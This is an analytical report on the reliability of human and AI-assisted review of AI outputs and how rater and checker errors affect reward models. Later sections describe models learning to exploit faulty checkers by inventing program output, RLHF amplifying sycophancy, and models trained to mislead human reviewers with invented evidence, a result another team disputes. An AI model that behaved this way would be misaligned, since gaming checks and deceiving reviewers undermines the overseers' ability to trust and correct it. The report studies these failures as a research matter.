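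Alnasser and colleagues checked their judge against one expert's labels for 320 replies, then used it on 32,340. The judge agreed with that expert 82.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a second expert. This doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than the second expert. Suppose an expert labels 90% of items correctly. A perfect judge would match 90% of the expert's labels, but a judge that made all the same errors would match 100%, so a team that chose between them using this expert's labels would pick the worse judge.

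Even small differences in general strictness matter if one person labels everything. The estimates by Borgohain and Mariathas imply that a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark criteria as met about 69% of the time, and one equally lenient about 82%. Such differences tend to cancel out in a panel, but a single expert's strictness or leniency affects every model's score in full. This matters less when a team is only comparing two models, because the same expert grades both, but it could determine whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

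Having a second expert independently label a random portion can reveal this gap, and giving the first expert some items twice shows how much of it comes from that expert's inconsistency. Neither step will expose a mistake that both experts make. Three developers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI found the unfair tests by examining the problems a capable model kept failing. A team can look for shared mistakes in the same way, by having experts re-examine gold labels that conflict with other kinds of strong evidence, such as a working program that fails its test.

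## Does AI assistance make reviewers more accurate?

Skilled developers approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed unfair tests, so expertise alone doesn't make a human check reliable. Another way to strengthen the check is to give reviewers an AI assistant that looks up facts, points out possible faults or suggests an answer. Reviewers over-rely on the assistant when they follow its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they ignore its correct advice. An assistant that only makes people trust AI more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and the two changes can cancel out in average accuracy. An AI developer can get the AI's answer without paying a reviewer, so the value of the check depends on whether reviewers still catch the AI's errors.

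### Routing by confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested both AI assistance and a way of dividing the work between people and AI on a fact-checking task. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

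The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which the team had trained on demonstrations written by skilled people. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained whether each claim fitted the quotes, and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters, who came from Prolific and had no special training in fact-checking, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes of five or six raters per sentence were right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, though the appendix gives 84.7% for the same experiment.

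The AI therefore beat people overall, but it was much less accurate on some sentences than on others. Jain and colleagues used its confidence to decide which sentences people should judge:

1. The AI checks the same sentence 50 times. An automatic test discards attempts with formatting errors, which leaves about 33 on average.
2. The most common verdict becomes the AI's answer, and the share of attempts that reached it becomes the AI's confidence. If 20 out of 33 attempts call the sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61.
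3. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's verdict stands.
4. If it is 0.62 or lower, people judge the sentence, and their majority verdict replaces the AI's.

Human reviewers judged 280 sentences, or 15% of the set. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the human majority's corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

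Routing worked because the AI's confidence fell when its accuracy fell, and because people had much less trouble than the AI with the same sentences. The gain may be slightly exaggerated, since the team chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences it used to measure the gain. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement didn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

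### Evidence without a verdict

People can contribute most on the low-confidence sentences, but an AI assistant is also most likely to mislead them there. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people each. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI checker's output, and the tenth worked alone. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences. The figure marked "about" was calculated from the other published numbers.

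| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the small overall improvement could be due to chance. Raters who saw only search results and quotes improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. This was the only form of assistance that clearly raised overall accuracy.

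Raters over-relied on the AI when its verdict came with its reasoning or a confidence score, which made the verdict more convincing. A verdict on its own also seemed to lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the tutorial told them to be critical, the assistant's box carried a notice that it could be misleading, and every verdict was labeled "could be incorrect".

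Quotes may have helped because the AI often found a useful page even when it drew the wrong conclusion. A rater who sees the passage without the conclusion can still get the answer right. Search results without the selected quotes made almost no difference, so raters seem to have benefited from the AI picking out the relevant lines.

Another group saw two complete AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This is a simple form of debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Raters in this group didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of raters working alone. The test put debate at a disadvantage because the team had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Raters also had to read about twice as much text as those in any other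 group, and may have ignored most of it.

Every form of assistance also made raters slower. Jain and colleagues offered further groups of raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them just as much with the bonus as without it.

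These results apply to sentences on which the AI was unsure. On easier sentences, where the AI was usually right, some of the more leading forms of assistance gave better results than quotes did. But the AI alone did better still, so there was no reason to have people judge those sentences.

### When raters had practised

To test how well the whole system could work, Jain and colleagues had 264 people judge the low-confidence sentences with search results and quotes, then took the majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of these 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study and two percentage points above routing the low-confidence sentences to unassisted people.

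Assistance may not account for all of those two points. The unassisted raters in the comparison came from the first experiment, while the assisted group was open to people who had taken part before. Practice made a large difference. When the team later repeated the unassisted test with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences. The last figure is only one point below the individual accuracy of the assisted raters behind the 91.3% result. Some of the rise may also have come from weaker raters dropping out.

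Quotes no longer helped these practised raters. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotes. Showing the complete output, including verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for unassisted raters.

A likely reason is that the assistant mainly made up for a skill the raters lacked at first. Someone new to fact-checking may not know what to search for or which sentence on a page settles the question, so a few well-chosen quotes help. After checking dozens of sentences, the same person can find those quotes unaided. But a misleading verdict from the assistant can still sway experienced raters, even though their own judgment has improved. A company that tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it long after it has started to lower accuracy.

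### Routing on other tasks

Fact-checking suits this kind of system because people can look up the answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried routing on a much broader set of 1,886 questions. These included questions about graduate-level science, long stories, and whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving deceptively. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

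On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini. That is about four questions and could easily be chance. The researchers estimate that their test had only a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect so small.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfectly routing each question to a person or the AI could have raised accuracy by 8.9 points over the AI alone. Those questions were hard to identify because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. People were good at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get personal information, while the AI was better at spotting technical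 threats.

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), tested whether developers could use such patterns. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. They wrote the strengths that Xu and colleagues had found into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and sent it to the AI or to people. On average, this routing scored about one point lower than using the AI for every question.

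Routing by confidence did not work well either. For their main tests, Shi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer, and kept the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results. Even with that advantage, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the people or the AI alone. A perfect router would have reached 78.0% overall accuracy, compared with 62.5% for unassisted people and 65.3% for Sonnet. Both models are weaker than the best of late 2026, and the team chose tasks that were hard for AI, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

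One of the failures shows a limit of measuring confidence by repetition. In some questions, people had to decide whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse. On 39 questions about dangerous instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while people had answered correctly. Its measured confidence was therefore as high as possible, so the router never used the human answers to those questions. Repetition reveals noise but not bias, so a team that sends people only low-confidence items will prevent them from reviewing many of the AI's most consistent mistakes.

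### Suggested answers and divided tasks

Xu and colleagues also tested assistance on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, which is less than one question lower on a 122-question test.

Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, so they did not clearly get better at catching errors. The researchers describe this pattern as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind team's definition, because people did no worse than they had without help. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

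In the other version, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on questions that required web searches, but fell to zero on the deception questions. For a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. People can answer every smaller question correctly and still miss the error if the AI leaves out an important one.

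### Checking an answer after reading it

In the DeepMind study, people who saw evidence without a verdict did not over-rely on the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead studied people who learned the AI's answer before trying to check it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Hardly anyone knew the answers, and participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Participants then questioned an AI model, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked. (The introduction to the experiment mentions GPT-4, but the method section and the appendix both describe GPT-3.5.) The researchers gave each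 person four questions, chosen so that the model answered exactly three correctly when asked directly.

Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. After talking to it, they scored 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting its answers. When the AI's direct answer was wrong, they got the question right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). In 20 of those 72, the AI had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Both methods depend on the AI being inconsistent, so they would fail with a model that repeated the same mistake throughout the conversation.

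Half of the participants first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. After the conversation, they had typically raised the odds they gave to the AI's answer about threefold, while the others had raised them fivefold. Participants who read the arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, but this finding came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a significant improvement. The result agrees with the DeepMind debate test in that arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong answer.

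In the second experiment, participants had more time and better tools, and the AI was now the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched for evidence. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

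GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants scored 74% without the list of suggested points and 73% with it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have wasted participants' time. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer usually contains many correct statements. Someone who checks a translation and finds that four of the five words are right may feel that the whole answer is correct, although the fifth word is the one that matters. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who were paid $15 for every correct answer.

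Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. The people working with the AI may have done better overall by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't require telling good AI answers from bad ones, and it helps less as AI models become able to answer everything the reviewer can.

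### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out faults in a piece of work and leaves a person to decide what to do about them. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, looked for bugs in code that another model had written. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. That was a common outcome at the time. Recchia and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better.

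Several tests from 2026 involve peer review of scientific papers, which resembles reviewing AI answers because both require finding faults in long, technical text. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments on 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The AI reviewers had a larger share of comments that were correct, important and well supported than the top-rated human reviewer did. They also raised valid criticisms that people had missed, so an AI critic can give a human reviewer useful leads.

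But the AI reviewers' comments overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' did. A person who consulted three AI critics would get fewer new ideas than one who consulted three colleagues, and might take the critics' agreement as confirmation. The study compared AI comments with human ones and did not test whether people judged papers better after reading the AI comments.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small experiment in which four people received the same AI-written critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers at a 2025 conference had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the range shrank from five points to one. With one paper and four raters, this could be chance. If the critique did narrow the range, it may have helped everyone understand the paper better,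 or it may have anchored them all to the same view, a possibility the 2026 paper itself raises. Either way, the record would no longer include the opinion of the reviewer who gave a 3.

People can also use critics to choose what to inspect. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot of AI-written reviews for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The organizers used OpenAI's o4-mini to flag possible problems in the reviews, then read every flagged review. Because o4-mini did not have the papers, it could detect inappropriate or confused comments but could not check claims against the text. Its flags also determined which reviews the organizers inspected, so their inspection couldn't show how many problems it had missed.

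### Raters who use chatbots without saying so

Some raters who are supposed to work alone may ask a chatbot. The chatbot then gives them a verdict with a fluent explanation, which is the kind of help that caused the most over-reliance in the DeepMind study. The team still records their labels as independent.

How often raters use chatbots for preference labelling is uncertain. An early and widely quoted estimate comes from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, who in 2023 had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. This estimate doesn't transfer directly to rating work. Summarizing is slow for a person and easy for a chatbot, whereas a rater can choose between two short answers with one click and so has less reason to use one. Chatbots are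 more tempting when the answers are long or raters must explain their choices in writing. They have also become far better and more common since 2023, so the rate could now be higher than the estimate.

Even careful research can't always rule out chatbot use. Recchia and colleagues banned chatbots in their second experiment and had participants record their screens, which is expensive and intrusive for routine work. Shi and colleagues explicitly prohibited outside help in only one of their eight datasets, and they don't know what participants used.

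When reviewers in the unassisted group secretly use AI, assistance looks less harmful than it is. Suppose people who work alone catch 40% of an AI's errors, and people who see an AI answer catch 20%. If 30% of the supposedly unassisted group consult a chatbot that makes the same errors, that group will catch only 34%, and the measured effect of assistance will shrink from 20 percentage points to 14.

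Raters' use of chatbots also undermines gold labels. A team that compares an AI judge with "independent" human labels may partly be comparing the judge with another model, or with itself. High agreement won't reveal this, because careful raters should also agree with a good judge. It is more useful to check items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A rater who repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as one chatbot, and works too fast to have read the material, has probably been using it. A single matching mistake isn't enough evidence, because two people can honestly reach the same wrong answer.

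### Mistakes that follow the AI's

The clearest evidence of how assistance changes people's errors comes from Shi and colleagues. One group of participants saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. The designers tried to prevent deference by showing the answers in random order and hiding which one Sonnet preferred. Another group worked through smaller questions that Gemini had written and, in many cases, already answered. Three people answered each question, and the table gives the accuracy of their combined answer:

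| | Overall | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| With Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by two points or less, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Across the 3,957 questions, people with Sonnet's help corrected about 220 fewer of its errors and correctly answered about 190 more of the questions that Sonnet got right. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, but a system that already has Sonnet's answers gains nothing from the 190 extra right answers and loses the 220 corrections.

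People's errors followed the AI's more closely when they had assistance, based on a calculation from the published figures. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 without assistance to 0.62 with it. For Gemini, it rose from about 0.41 to 0.68. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, so by this measure a group of assisted people was no more independent of the AI than a second AI model would have been.

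The size of these changes is uncertain. Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also worked without web search on two datasets where the models used for comparison had it. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points when people saw Sonnet's suggestions. But Sonnet got only about 60 of those questions wrong, too few to account for most of the lost corrections.

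In some cases, people came to share the AI's mistakes. In one conversation, an AI assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people recognized this as deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the assistant had been truthful, and two of the three people who read its justification agreed, although the correct answer was also on the screen. In another case, people accepted Sonnet's wrong answer but reported less confidence than the unassisted group, so they seem to have followed the AI despite having doubts.

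Errors also usually vary less among assisted reviewers. In Recchia's second experiment, the ten people who worked without an AI answer scored from 50% to 90%. Those who saw GPT-4's answers had almost the same average, but their scores varied only a third as much, or half as much if they also had its list of points to look up. Anyone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The answers may have kept weak reviewers from scoring badly, but they may also have held back strong ones, since two of the ten unassisted people scored higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers.

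Assistance can occasionally lead people to different answers instead of the same one. In one case, participants had to name a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Gemini had the right answer, but its smaller questions started each of the three participants from a different fact, and they ended with three different wrong names. These errors are less dangerous than shared ones because the team can see from the disagreement that something is wrong.

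## What do reviewers' errors do to the trained model?

Reviewers who make different mistakes add noise to the training data, and a model can still learn from fairly noisy data. When reviewers all make the same mistake, the model learns it. Researchers study both cases by adding known errors to trusted labels or a trusted automatic checker, then measuring how much worse the trained model gets. Their results seem to conflict, since some models do almost as well with 30% of the labels wrong, while others collapse because of an error that was rare at first. Much of the difference comes from the kind of error each team added.

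### What random flips do to a reward

Suppose that a share p of accurate labels would favour answer A, and that careless reviewers reverse a share e of all labels at random. A label in the final dataset favours A if it did so originally and nobody reversed it, or if it originally favoured B and somebody did:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The table applies the formula with 20% of labels reversed, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn each preference into a reward gap:

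| Accurate labels favouring A | Labels favouring A after flips | Correct reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Answer A still wins in every row, and would at any flip rate below 50%. But the gaps shrink, and the largest shrink most, so an overwhelming preference looks much like a strong one. Noise also makes each label less informative, so finding out which of two answers of nearly equal quality people prefer takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

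Collecting more labels would not correct a preference that raters share. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.41 higher. A short answer that unbiased raters would prefer to a longer one 55% of the time then wins only 45% of those comparisons.

Real errors often lie between these two cases, because some items are harder to judge than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the flip rate depend on the answers' length, readability and similarity in quality. Uneven flip rates can distort comparisons even if every flip is accidental. If 90% of accurate labels favour one answer but reviewers reverse 40% of labels, the learned gap is 0.32. A 70% preference with 10% of labels reversed gives a gap of 0.66, so the weaker preference looks about twice as strong. If a convincing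 error misleads 60% of reviewers, the 90% preference becomes 42%, and the reward model learns the wrong order.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose choice blindness experiment is described earlier, also tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on these pairs, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels. The two models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion.

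The strength of the reward signal was the average gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. It halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula predicts halving at about 19% for pairs on which 90% of people agree and 25% for very close pairs, so the two models fall on either side of the prediction. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher reward, changed far less:

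| Training labels reversed | Accuracy lost by DeBERTa | Test pairs on which its choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Halving the signal may not be a serious problem, because if every gap shrank by half, the ranking of answers would stay the same and a developer could compensate by optimizing harder. The last column is more worrying. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa's choice changed on 11% of the test pairs, but about 5% became right and 6% became wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. The reversed labels did not cause all of these changes, since two models trained on the same clean labels would also differ on some pairs. Still, a team that monitors only accuracy could miss a substantial change in which answers its reward model scores higher.

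The correlation between reward and answer length also rose as the labels got noisier, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random reversals do not favour long answers, so the noise probably weakened the model's ability to judge content more than its existing bias toward long answers.

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels in two further tests, choosing different pairs each time. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps left the signal largely intact, but reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's choices changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. This is surprising because a wrong label on an easy pair produces a larger update to the reward model during training. Perhaps many other examples teach the model what an easy pair would, such as that a relevant answer is better than an irrelevant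 one, while fewer teach the fine distinctions.

Reviewers make more mistakes on close pairs, so their errors could be more harmful than the same number of random ones. But Wu reversed every label in the closest group, while real reviewers get many close pairs right. Also, a pair that is close for a small reward model may be easy for a person.

The experiment has other limits. Commercial reward models are much larger, commonly with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Gemma's results suggest that size may help. HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and already contained many disputed labels. Wu tested each reward model by having it pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and did not train a language model on the damaged rewards. The reward model trained with half of the labels reversed picked no better than random, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers.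 Quality was judged by the reward model trained on the original labels, so that model was bound to look best.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 10% more flipped labels can cut performance by 30%. Xu, Ye and colleagues cite this result, but it describes only the steepest part of the curve. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained T5-Large, a small model by today's standards, directly on preference labels for summaries and conversations. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model they had started from, using a larger reward model's judgments as the truth.

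When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped even with 45% of labels wrong. The formula may explain this pattern. It multiplies the difference between a preference and an even split by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. This factor falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as the flip rate rises from 10 to 20%, but from 0.2 to zero as it rises from 40 to 50%.

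Gao, Alon and Metzler also found that noise concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as noise spread evenly, which seems to contradict Wu. The results probably differ because their noise could at worst make the labels on close pairs random, while Wu's reversals consistently trained the model to prefer the wrong answer on those pairs.

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often replaces the reward model. It compares an answer with an answer key or runs tests on a program, and gives a reward from 0 to 1. No person judges the answers, but researchers can control the errors exactly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems. They picked a share of the problems at random and reversed the test results of every program the model wrote for them. Compared with training without reversed results,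 the model's score stayed within one percentage point when this share was 20% or less and within about two points at 30%, but fell sharply from 40%. The true loss could be larger, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

These errors were unusually easy for training to tolerate because Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time the model returned to a problem. A reward that was wrong on one pass was therefore usually right on the next, whereas a mistake in an answer key persists on every pass.

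In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answers to mathematics problems in the training data with wrong ones that a model had produced. Average accuracy on the test problems fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the training answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier work had reported that even completely wrong answers did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work were correct.

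Their second experiment is the closest to reviewers' real errors because it used mistakes that people had actually made instead of artificial flips. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset people built to teach models to turn questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones, although few datasets have such a high error rate.

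*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports less harm from the same kind of wrong answer. Models trained with up to 30% wrong answers mostly performed close to those trained on clean data. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even at 70%, while a Llama model got worse at 50%. The paper conflicts with Zhu and Kang less than the two titles suggest, since both found small losses at low error rates.

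Noise may also look harmless because of the model chosen for a study, since bad labels do little harm to a model that has already learned the test's answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems in a popular mathematics test when given the first 60% of each, so the test was probably in its earlier training data. Its score on that test rose by 21.4 points even when the rewards were random.

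### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error gives the model nothing to learn, because no change in its answers makes the error more likely. A checker that wrongly accepts answers with a certain feature rewards the model for producing that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such faults into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, against it:

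| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses some rewards at random | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Progress stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Progress stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

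The two words had different effects because the models learned the habits that go with them. A model trained with the "Certainly" fault opened its answers politely and then did mostly correct arithmetic, while one trained with the "python" fault wrote imitation code and invented the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, 85.6% of answers were right after training with the correct checker, compared with 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The collapse could happen even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so measuring its error rate before training would not have predicted the outcome.

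Wrong rejections did less harm because the model could avoid them. When a checker rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of an error matters more than its rate, especially whether the model can find and repeat what triggers it.

By the same reasoning, a reviewer who rejects good answers at random mainly wastes some of the training. A reviewer who approves any answer with a confident tone or a long list of references does more harm, because a language model can produce both in any answer. The harm is greater when the feature replaces good work, like the imitation code, than when it accompanies good work, like "Certainly".

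### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects a mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training makes this bias stronger. In their account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward r, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

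new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of optimization. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model initially agrees 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all corrections share another, the model will agree 29% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 4 and 97% at β = 10. Strong optimization can therefore turn a fairly mild preference among raters into almost constant agreement by the model. If the gap favoured corrections by the same amount, a β of 4 would reduce agreement to about 3%.

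For agreement to grow, the reward gaps implied by the comparisons must favour it on average, so winning most comparisons is not enough. If agreeing answers win 55% of the votes in nine kinds of comparison but only 1% in a tenth, the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, and weak optimization reduces agreement. A few raters who firmly reject harmful flattery could therefore have a disproportionate influence, provided that the reward model learns how strongly they object.

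Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models have this bias. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a reward model select the best answer from larger and larger samples. Sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

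This is good evidence that optimization magnifies whatever bias the reward contains. It is weaker evidence that raters caused the bias, because the test did not examine their labels, and a reward model may also favour a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake.

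The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20%. The remedy requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Answers that become harder to judge

Reviewers can also make more errors as training progresses. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), people compared short clips of a simulated figure that was learning to stand, walk or run. After the first round of feedback, figures trained on human labels did better than figures trained on labels from a formula. By the last rounds, the clips looked so alike that people could no longer guide the figure as well as the formula could. The formula's labels had an advantage,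 because the same formula measured success. Still, people missed that the figure they had taught to "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

More troubling, a model may learn to make its mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models from 2023 and early 2024, Llama-2-7B on questions about long texts and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on programming. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a text and ten to judge a program. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one of the two versions of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. In programming, this rate rose by 18.3 points.

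Wen and colleagues report that the first model learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and the second learned to write wrong programs that passed the reviewers' own tests. The programming reward had encouraged this by counting a program as correct if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule was meant to imitate reviewers who wrote only two or three simple tests each.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. One corrected experiment can't rule out the effect elsewhere, but the 24-point increase is no longer a reliable estimate of the effect of ordinary training.

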